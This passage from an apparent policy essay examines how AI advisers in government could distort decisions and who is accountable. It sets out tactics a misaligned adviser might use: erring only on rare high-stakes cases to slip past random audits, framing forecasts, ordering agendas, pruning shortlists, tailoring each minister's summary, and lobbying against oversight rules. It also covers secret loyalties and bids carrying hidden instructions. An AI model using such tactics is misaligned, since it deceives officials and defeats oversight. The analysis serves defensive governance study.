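The model's main argument for giving subordinates more freedom is that people put more effort into proposals that the boss will not overturn. This argument fits AI badly. A language model's effort does not depend on this incentive, so a government that gives up control to one gets less in return.

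The right to overrule still has some value when the boss is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole note that she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that rules out the worst options. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly treats human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and has real power to override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the approver needs competence and time, and a minister with forty items to read may not have the time.

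### Why an average can mislead

The calculation above assumes that unwanted recommendations are spread at random. Ordinary errors may be roughly random, but a misaligned adviser might do its job well on routine matters and give unwanted recommendations only on the few decisions that affect its aim.

Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 decisions involve €100,000 each and the other ten involve €100 million each. The table compares an adviser that gives unwanted recommendations in a random 5 per cent of cases with one that does so only in the ten largest.

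| | Fails at random | Fails only in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that officials would want | 95% | 99% |
| Unwanted choices if *E* = 0.3 throughout | 31.5 | 6.3 |
| Money in those choices | €35 million | €630 million |
| Unwanted choices if *E* = 0.9 for the ten largest | 31.2 | 0.9 |
| Money in those choices | €7.6 million | €90 million |

The adviser that fails only in the largest decisions has the better average, but it puts 18 times as much money into unwanted choices as the other adviser. Governments usually examine large decisions more closely, so the last two rows assume that officials are independently informed about 90 per cent of them. The extra scrutiny helps a great deal, but the gap is still nearly twelvefold.

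An auditor who read 50 of the 1,000 files at random would miss all ten large decisions about 60 per cent of the time. Reading the most expensive files first would be better, though cost is an imperfect guide, since appointing the head of a regulator costs almost nothing and can matter for a decade.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a related possibility, that rare misaligned actions might happen to occur in situations where they could have large effects. The company expects such coincidences to be rare.

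### Setting the agenda

Suppose a cabinet receives 40 proposals for a meeting but has time to discuss only 12. If the AI adviser sorts them, it can put an independent audit of a bus contract among the 28 that ministers approve or postpone without discussion. It can do this without telling the ministers anything false, and most of them will never think about the audit.

A misaligned adviser could also exploit timing. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis of urgent decisions, a boss with little time makes only a cursory check, so a subordinate might gain by delivering an unwanted proposal late. They add that lateness could itself be a warning sign, but a cabinet would notice the pattern only if somebody recorded when the adviser's papers arrived.

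An AI adviser that prepares a meeting sorts the papers for everyone attending. When a minister asks a chatbot to sort her papers, the order affects only her own reading, and any colleague can still raise an audit that the chatbot ranked low. Not every advisory post includes preparing meetings, and the published tasks of the Emirati cabinet's adviser do not mention it.

### Removing options from a shortlist

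Suppose eight companies bid for the buses, the system shortlists three, and a commission studies those three carefully. If the system ranked the best bid fourth, studying the shortlist will not lead the commission to it. To correct the system, the commission would need information about the excluded bids.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the subordinate investigates options and chooses which of them to tell the boss about. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies their distinction between formal and real authority to AI and concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off.

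An official who asks a chatbot to name the best three of eight bids can still consider the other five. If the procurement rules let an AI system decide the shortlist, those five are eliminated, and a commission member who wants one back needs grounds for reopening a closed stage. Rejected companies can at least appeal, but a policy option that never reached the cabinet, such as a travel card that passengers could buy with cash, has no bidder to challenge its exclusion.

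### Framing and forecasting

Suppose Bid A costs €16 million plus €1 million a year in repairs, and Bid B costs €20 million plus €700,000 a year. Over twelve years Bid A is cheaper by €400,000. Over fifteen years Bid B is cheaper by €500,000. Either period is defensible for a bus, so an adviser that favours the manufacturer behind Bid B can make that bid the cheaper one by choosing fifteen years.

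The adviser has more room to skew the repair costs because they are forecasts. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the boss can verify, from soft information, which she can treat only as a suggestion. The purchase price is hard information, but the estimate of the repair bill in year nine stays soft until that year. By then a wrong forecast will look like bad luck, and the officials who relied on it may have moved to other jobs.

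An official who gets a forecast from a chatbot weighs it against whatever other estimates are available. If the same forecast comes from the cabinet's own adviser, the finance ministry may build its budget on it, and a department that disagrees has to explain why its numbers differ from the government's, even though the adviser's title doesn't make the forecast any better.

### Access to confidential papers

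Officials are supposed to keep secrets out of public chatbots, but an adviser with a cabinet seat could receive secret papers for every meeting.

Suppose those papers show that the finance minister dislikes Bid B for its price and the employment minister dislikes it for the lost jobs. An adviser trying to get Bid B chosen could stress fuel savings to the finance minister and a promised repair workshop to the employment minister. Both points might be true, but if each minister received only their own summary, neither would see that the adviser had tailored its case.

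The same access is worth granting because it makes honest advice much better. An adviser that knows only what is in the newspapers cannot say whether a contract conflicts with last month's secret decision. However, confidentiality also reduces the number of people who could spot a slant in the advice. Any bus engineer can criticise a published forecast, but hardly any would see one in a cabinet paper.

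### Consultation by default

People usually consult a chatbot when they are unsure or in a hurry. A rule that requires an AI adviser to analyze every item also brings it into decisions where officials already had a firm view.

Suppose an official consults a chatbot on 200 of her 1,000 decisions, with the same *e* and *a* as before, and is independently informed 70 per cent of the time (*E* = 0.7). She will accept 2.7 unwanted recommendations. If a new rule extends the consultation to all 1,000 decisions, the number rises to 13.5. If the ministry then decides it no longer needs its own analysts, and *E* falls to 0.3, the number rises to 31.5. This count leaves out the good recommendations she would otherwise not have had, but it suggests that a government should worry less about the rule than about losing the analysts afterwards.

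Everyone may also start from the required analysis. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports interviews with workers whose employers use AI. In all five of its management cases, the employer had built the system into the workflow, and one interviewee said that the AI recommendation "becomes the starting point". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues more generally that organisational rules can give a machine's output authority, which increases the machine's influence without any change in its capabilities. Such rules do not guarantee lasting influence, however, as the effect of Kentucky's mandatory risk scores faded within a few years.

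### One model advising many bodies

A transport ministry recommends Bid B, the finance ministry finds the price reasonable and the audit office sees no problem. If all three offices relied on the same model, these seemingly separate opinions may be closer to one.

If three unrelated advisers each gave an unwanted recommendation 5 per cent of the time, all three would give it in about one case in 8,000. Three copies of the same model might all give it in nearly one case in 20. The rate in real offices would lie somewhere between the two, because offices hold different files and ask different questions.

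A formal seat adds less to this route than to the others, because officials in many countries already use the same few commercial models, and nobody coordinates or records this use. But formal standing can put one system at successive stages of a single decision. The Emirati plan, for example, gives the same system a seat in the cabinet and in the ministerial council that advises the cabinet. If the council's recommendation reflects the system's advice, and the system then assesses that recommendation for the cabinet, the second assessment adds little independent scrutiny.

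### Rules about AI itself

Suppose a government considers a rule requiring a person to analyse every contract above €10 million independently before reading the AI's recommendation. The cabinet's AI adviser estimates that the rule would cost €30 million a year and delay hospital equipment by two months, and suggests exempting systems that "only advise". Ministers may find this advice reasonable, and it may be right.

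An AI adviser that comments on every item will also comment on a rule that affects its own role, unless it is barred from doing so. A human consultant whose contract depended on the rule would have to declare an interest, and might have to leave the room. A minister who asks a chatbot about the rule has at least chosen to ask, and can ask somebody else instead.

This seems the most worrying route because its effects can compound. A rule that weakens independent checking lowers *E* for all later decisions, including those about AI. The ordinary tendency of models to overrate AI, described earlier, would push in the same direction even without a hidden plan.

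### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the state even if no AI system schemed against them. It starts from the claim that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and they can refuse to do so. Elections are the visible means of control, but this dependence restrains even autocrats, who need people to run their police. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to them.

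AI could make every state more like a rentier state. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, taxes would come mainly from them. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI systems might also write and interpret laws that people could no longer follow without AI help. Politicians would stay in office and citizens would still vote, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

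Governments would have a respectable reason for each step. A rival state might be gaining an advantage, or the software might be cheaper than officials and harder to bribe. Every system might do exactly what its users asked. The argument is therefore quite different from the case of a misaligned adviser, though the two could combine.

A cabinet with an AI member needs taxpayers and soldiers as much as before. A government would depend less on people if it replaced thousands of officials who could object to an order, so the Emirati target of moving half of government services to AI agents is more relevant here than the cabinet seat. A seat could still matter if the adviser's recommendations made such targets look cheaper or safer than they were.

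Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passively carried along by technology. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that usually accompany a disruptive technology. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives his objection some support, since it brought down a government and probably left civil servants wary of algorithms.

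Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that it may only move the problem. If a state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide is not the most likely future. But the citizens who punished past failures could withhold their votes, labour and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues are describing a time when the labour and taxes would matter much less. Much depends on whether the backlash comes before then. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

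### Are the present seats only symbolic?

The simplest objection to this argument is that no AI system with a seat is known to have changed a decision, which is mostly true today.

In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic considered "decision sabotage" in major governments, in which a model uses its control over what reaches decision-makers to promote its own interests. It judged that, after AI developers themselves, governments accounted for most of the remaining risk. Its main reassurance was that it had found no coherent goals of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Its safety case also relied partly on the expectation that governments would adopt AI cautiously. One development that would call its conclusions into question was a major government that uses Claude coming to rely heavily on such a system for high-stakes decisions. Anthropic acknowledged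 that it could see little of how governments use its models.

Formal standing would weaken the argument from caution, and it might also make the sabotage easier. Anthropic expected that a model would have to choose strategically what to show people across many conversations with decision-makers and their advisers. An adviser that gives every minister an assessment of every subject might need far fewer conversations.

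Anthropic has also become slightly less reassuring about its models' goals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers many kinds of harm besides sabotage in governments.

Symbolic posts can also become real ones. The Emirati government went from a one-line announcement to 32 specialised advisers in under fifteen months. Rules written for a harmless, symbolic system may still be in force when a far more capable model is given the same title, and a government that has praised its AI minister abroad will find it awkward to take the title away.

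### Is a named adviser easier to watch?

A chatbot can have authority without a title. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that users may defer to an AI system simply because they believe it is more competent than they are. If a minister defers to a chatbot she uses through a private account, her colleagues may never know. A named AI adviser with a record of every recommendation seems much better.

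In their work on personhood, Leibo and colleagues call an entity "addressable" if it has a stable name or location, so that others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences. A cabinet adviser could be addressable. Auditors could compare its recommendations on 300 tenders and see whether one manufacturer won too often, which is impossible when the advice is scattered across 300 officials' accounts.

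This is the strongest objection, and it holds wherever the government keeps complete records and lets somebody outside the cabinet examine them. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Kazakhstan has published its system's recommendations. Records are also better at exposing a steady bias than a single biased recommendation on an important decision. A formal adviser has greater reach than a hidden chatbot, which usually misleads one office at a time, so the adviser's greater visibility has to make up for that reach.

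### Human advisers have agendas too

The subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model are people, who recommend projects that bring them perks, help their careers or save them work. Human advisers to governments have also taken bribes, which is why Rama wanted a machine. An AI system has no relatives who could profit from a contract, and on many tenders it might well be less biased than the official it replaced.

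The objection shows that AI advice isn't dangerous merely because the adviser could have aims of its own. Governments have always managed with such advisers, partly because they can guess what a trade association, for example, wants, and partly because other advisers want something else. Park cites an argument by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole that advocates present selective evidence but competition between them limits the problem. That competition weakens if copies of one model replace the rival advisers, and nobody can guess an aim that arose by accident in training.

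Human agendas can also help a misaligned adviser. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that executives may selectively endorse evidence that supports a decision they already prefer. A transport minister who already wants Bid B needs only a respectable reason to give his colleagues, and a recommendation from the cabinet's official AI adviser would serve him better than one from ChatGPT.

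## Who can change what an AI adviser says?

A minister who wants Bid B could also try to change the adviser itself. At least five parties can do this: the developer that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the agency that writes its instructions, whoever supplies its documents, and outsiders who plant text in those documents.

### Five parties and one tender

Suppose the transport ministry's AI system scores the two bus bids out of 100 and gives Bid A 78 and Bid B 74.

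The developer could reverse this result by releasing a new version of the model, even if it wasn't thinking about buses. If it trained the new version to be more cautious, the model might give young firms lower scores, and the same files might produce scores of 74 and 78.

The host runs the model on its own computers. To save money, it might switch the ministry to a smaller model or cut off the ends of long files, in which case the last pages of Bid A's maintenance plan might never reach the model.

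The agency that writes an AI adviser's instructions can change its advice most quickly. Adding a sentence about the importance of a long delivery record would favour the manufacturer behind Bid B, and someone could delete that sentence the next day.

Whoever supplies the documents can leave out the repair records of the present fleet. The remaining documents would all be genuine.

Outsiders can change what an AI adviser says by hiding instructions in the documents it reads, because a language model does not reliably distinguish its instructions from its documents. A ministry can ignore documents from most strangers, but it has to read the bids it receives for contracts, and a bid can contain a hidden instruction.

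The first three parties are often separate organisations. For Diella they are OpenAI, Microsoft and AKSHI, the agency whose tenders prosecutors are investigating. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a draft clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies. The clause similarly gives separate duties to the developer, the operator that hosts the model, the integrator that configures it and the company that delivers the finished product. GSA also asked whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models. A covert change to such a model could affect decisions even if the contractor stayed the same.

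Such clauses cover the AI that agencies buy, but not how officials may use AI to choose between bidders. In October 2026 the United States had no federal acquisition rule on this use, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### A change that users noticed

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

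Users noticed within hours because the answers had nothing to do with the questions. If the same person had told an AI procurement adviser to give slightly more weight to long delivery records, every answer would still have fitted its question. The case shows how easily one person with access to the prompt can change a chatbot's politics, but it is a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a subtler change.

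### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute over who controls a government's AI began with contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

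On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

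Two formal designations followed in early March under different laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers manipulation by "any person".

On 27 August 2026, the California court set aside the first designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company a proper chance to respond, and had not shown that Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk. By then the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company. The judge cited conduct that seemed inconsistent with a fear of sabotage, including an email in which the Pentagon's negotiator told Anthropic "we are very close here" just after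 the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority agreed that the constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which applied the narrower law. Anthropic can therefore still be shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain despite having won one case.

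On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

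### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government produced no evidence that it could. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could "poison" future versions before delivering them.

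The appeals majority accepted a version of this argument, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using AI that remains "trapped in amber". It held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not doubt the company's good intentions.

The technical part of this argument is sound, and it applies to civilian advisers too. A ministry could keep the version that scored the buses correctly, but that version would be outdated within two years, and every update gives the developer another chance to change the scores. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it. These tests are useful, but the experiments with planted aims described earlier suggest that they could miss a hidden bias.

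But the argument applies to every supplier, so replacing Anthropic would give another company the same influence. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the judge noted that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

The government therefore needs a reason to trust Anthropic less than its competitors, and it has offered several. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to its two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders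 do have good reason to want software whose permitted uses don't depend on calling the supplier.

But a restriction written into a contract differs from a change hidden in a model. The Pentagon knew about the two restrictions and could buy from someone else, as both sides accepted. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that the 2018 law targets deceptive acts and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. Whichever reading of the law is right, a supplier that quietly changes its model is a greater risk to a government that relies on AI advice than one that announces what it will not do.

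### Pressure from the customer

Henderson also said the ruling would mean that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She was concerned with how AI systems are used, but the same pressure could affect the advice they give.

Suppose a government has promised that a bus subsidy will create 10,000 jobs, but its AI adviser keeps estimating 3,000. Even without an order to change the estimate, a supplier that could lose all its government contracts has a reason to train the next version to be more optimistic about official programmes. The threat of losing those contracts would be credible in the United States, where the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun cutting off Claude within about a week of Trump's order.

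Pressure of this kind may be harder to uncover than a supplier's commercial bias. A ministry has good reason to investigate a supplier it suspects of favouring its own products, but much less reason to investigate an adviser that keeps agreeing with it. The Anthropic dispute was about permitted uses, not corrupted advice, and no public evidence shows that either side changed what Claude told officials.

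### The US neutrality rules

The United States already regulates the political content of the models its agencies buy. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

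The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include the two requirements, and suppliers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its risks, user guidance, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, results of bias tests, and details of any changes made by a company between the developer and the agency. National security systems are exempt. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

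The optional disclosures seem the most useful part. An agency that had Grok's system prompt and a record of its changes could have found the cause of the South Africa answers in minutes. But an agency that buys through a reseller may not get this information, because the developer has to cooperate.

The ban covers only intentional bias, and most of the political slant that researchers have measured in ordinary models was probably unintended. A developer could therefore sell a left-leaning model without breaking the ban. The truthfulness requirement might cover some of these models, such as those whose mistakes about economics tend to favor one political side.

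A bigger problem is that the government judges whether its own advisers are neutral. The first draft of GSA's contract clause, from March 2026, gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". It would also have let the government use a supplier's AI for any "lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connected this provision to the Anthropic dispute. The June draft dropped both the example and the provision. It also made suppliers liable for the cost of removing a model only if they failed to correct a violation after written notice, and required the government to explain its finding.

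These are real protections against arbitrary pressure, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of the June draft (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA's final version, issued around 1 October, included further changes that industry had requested and took effect on 19 October (Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

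### Secret loyalty

The most serious change a supplier could make is one it hides from everybody, including most of its own staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their official users but covertly advance the interests of one person or a small group. If a system were openly loyal to a president, say, everyone would know whom it obeyed.

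Davidson and colleagues argue that the head of an AI company, or someone else with access to its training, could plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. The system would behave well in tests, so governments and armed forces would adopt it. If AI systems also did much of the work of building their successors, a loyal system could pass on its loyalty, perhaps to models that the person who planted it never touched. Their main worry is that such systems could help somebody seize power, especially once the systems control weapons.

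An AI adviser with a secret loyalty might slant its advice only when a decision affected its patron, such as the choice of who regulates the patron's company. No AI adviser in government is known to have a secret loyalty, though researchers gave one to some of the AuditBench models.

### Steered or misaligned?

Suppose an auditor reviews 80 close tenders and finds that the AI adviser recommended the large manufacturer in 60 of them, while experts who judged the same bids without AI chose it in 40. The adviser is evidently biased, but the cause could be a hidden instruction, a secret loyalty, a wrong aim that arose by accident or a simple bias from the training data. The auditor cannot determine which from the adviser's own explanation.

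The auditor can learn more by repeating the 80 evaluations and changing one thing at a time. If the bias disappears when she restores last year's system prompt, the prompt change probably caused it. If it disappears when she removes one bidder's hidden text, that bidder probably caused it. This works only if the ministry has kept the old prompts, files and model version.

| Cause | What the auditor would find | Remedy |
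|---|---|---|
| Text planted by a bidder | Bias disappears without the text | Exclude the bidder and score the tender again |
| Altered instructions | Bias disappears with the old prompt | Restore the prompt and require a second person to approve changes |
| Selected documents | Bias disappears with the complete file | Fix in advance which documents the system receives |
| Host's settings | Bias disappears on another host | Enforce the contract or move the model |
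| Secret loyalty | Bias remains, and records or a witness show that someone planted it | Investigate the people, and replace the model and any successors it helped to build |
| Accidental aim | Bias remains, and nobody planted it | Withdraw or retrain the model and limit its access meanwhile |

In the last two cases, the bias is in the model's weights, and repeating the evaluations cannot show which case applies. Two models can give identical answers to every question an auditor asks, even if only one of them has a patron. The cases differ in how the model became biased, so the evidence is in training data, access records and the memories of the developer's staff. A ministry seldom has any of these. The US guidance advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, and GSA's June draft lets suppliers withhold them.

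A ministry that confuses the two causes may choose the wrong remedy. If it treats a secret loyalty as a training accident and asks the developer to retrain the model, the person who planted the loyalty may be able to plant it again. If it mistakes an accident for sabotage, it may punish an innocent supplier and buy from a competitor whose similar training methods have produced the same fault. The appeals majority could leave motive out because it had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. A ministry that wants a better adviser also has to find out what caused the fault.

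## Who is accountable when a decision rests on AI advice?

Unlike an auditor who reviews 80 tenders with a salary, time and access to the files, a company that has just lost a contract usually has only a letter from the ministry and a few days to decide whether to object.

In a hypothetical case, six companies bid to supply a transport ministry with forty buses. The ministry's AI system ranks a young domestic firm fifth. A commission of three officials signs the ranking unchanged, and the contract goes to a large foreign manufacturer. The domestic firm thinks its offer was the best and wants to know who must give it reasons, whom it can sue, who could be dismissed and who would pay.

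The formal answers are fairly reassuring, but they depend on a person having made the decision, and the commission may have done little more than sign it. The ministry has to explain the award, and the firm can take the ministry to court. The officials and the minister can lose their jobs. Any compensation comes from public money, unless the ministry can recover some of it from the system's supplier.

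### Whose decision was it?

British courts settled a similar question about human subordinates in 1943. An official had requisitioned a factory for the war effort in a minister's name, and its owner, a company called Carltona, challenged the order and lost. Under the Carltona principle, officials can exercise a minister's powers without any delegation, and the minister is responsible for how they do it (FTB Chambers, 2020). Illingworth describes the official as the minister's "alter ego", whose decision is constitutionally the minister's own, so Parliament can always question the minister about it.

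Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, told government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* that they could not assume the Carltona principle covers an automated system, or that a law allowing delegation to a person also allows delegation to a machine. Most such laws were passed before anyone in parliament had thought about the question. A public body that wants a system to decide cases alone should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to let it.

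The bus commission seems to avoid this problem because three people signed. English law lets officials take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. Sales thinks relying on an automated system could be lawful if the official can show that their oversight was meaningful and not just a token check, that they had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that they considered all the relevant data.

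The commission might struggle to meet that standard. If each of the six bids runs to 500 pages and a careful reader needs two minutes a page, reading them all takes 100 hours. An official with two working days could read about a sixth. In Britain, the firm's best argument might be that the commission signed the ranking without deciding anything.

A court might still accept a fairly thin review of the AI's advice. Butler argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the rule against delegation, meant to keep discretion with the responsible decision-maker, now allows a great deal of delegation. Judges have accepted for decades that ministers cannot read everything, so they may be slow to require a procurement commission to read everything.

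### A letter nobody had decided to send

In Australia, a taxpayer lost a case because an official had not read the letter he sent him. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template, and the software produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter by mistake and would cancel only a very small part of the interest.

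In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant, but held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision, despite the letter. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Tax Institute, 2018).

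Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown what looked like a decision by pointing to what its official had privately intended. He added that the expectation of human thought behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, because people and automated systems increasingly make decisions together.

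The majority's test could help or hurt the bus firm. If the commission never thought about the bids, the firm could argue that nobody made a valid award. But if the software had sent a letter telling the firm it had won, the ministry could use the same test to take the contract back. Kerr's approach, which depends on what the agency did and how others would understand it, would at least give the firm something definite to rely on or challenge. The majority did not claim that its test fits every kind of decision, and a letter template is very different from a language model, so an Australian court could treat the ranking differently.

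### When the score is the decision

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has considered whether a machine's output can be a decision before any person acts on it. The case began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

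EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

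The CJEU worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The ruling still allows scoring if, for example, a national law authorises it, but that law must include safeguards, such as the right to have a person review the case and to contest the result. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of the rule.

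The bus firm cannot use the ruling directly, because the rule protects human beings, not companies. A self-employed driver who bids for a school route might be able to.

The reasoning applies more widely than the rule, though. A commission that signs 98 of 100 rankings unchanged has formal authority over the awards, but the ranking largely decides them. The CJEU did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and frequent agreement may only mean that the system is usually right. To show that its commission really decides, a ministry would need some evidence from cases in which the commission examined the ranking closely and disagreed with it.

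### Who must give reasons?

A public authority that awards a contract on AI advice must give reasons for its decision, even if it does not know them. Under EU procurement law, a losing bidder for a large contract can ask why the authority rejected its offer and what advantages the winning offer had. The authority must normally wait at least ten days after announcing the result before it signs the contract, which gives the loser time to object. English public law has no general duty to give reasons, according to Sales, but particular statutes and the principle of fairness often require them.

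If the ministry tells the firm that it lost nine points because the tender required a workshop within 50 kilometres and its maintenance plan named none, the firm can check this against its own bid. It has no way to check an explanation that the system rated its plan "less mature" than the others.

The ministry could ask the AI system for better reasons once the firm complains, but the reasons it generates may not be the real ones. English courts already distrust new reasons that human officials offer after someone challenges their decision. Sales would allow some flexibility for automated systems, which often become slower if they must give reasons on the spot. But he wants courts to scrutinise late reasons, especially when the official responsible for the system cannot explain the result.

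A commission that wrote down its own reasons before signing would avoid much of this trouble. But its members would have to understand the bids well enough to give those reasons, and two days may not be enough time.

### Who can be sued, and who pays?

Rystrøm and colleagues name three parties that could be held accountable: the official who relied on the system, the agency that deployed it and the company that built it. The agency is usually the easiest to sue, because it awarded the contract and can pay.

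An organisation that relies on AI advice will have little success blaming the software. Air Canada tried this after its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

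In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said that a chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

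The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts. It also concerned a customer who relied on a false statement. In the bus case, the ministry relied on the system and the firm was harmed, so the firm would need a different legal claim, probably that the ministry broke the procurement rules. The tribunal's rejection of the excuse still carries over, so a ministry that adopts a system's ranking should expect a court to treat that ranking as the ministry's own.

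Suing the supplier is harder, since the firm has no contract with it, but an American case may make it easier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether the claim was correct. The EU's new product liability law also covers software, but it compensates people for harm such as injury or damaged property, so it does not cover a company's lost profits.

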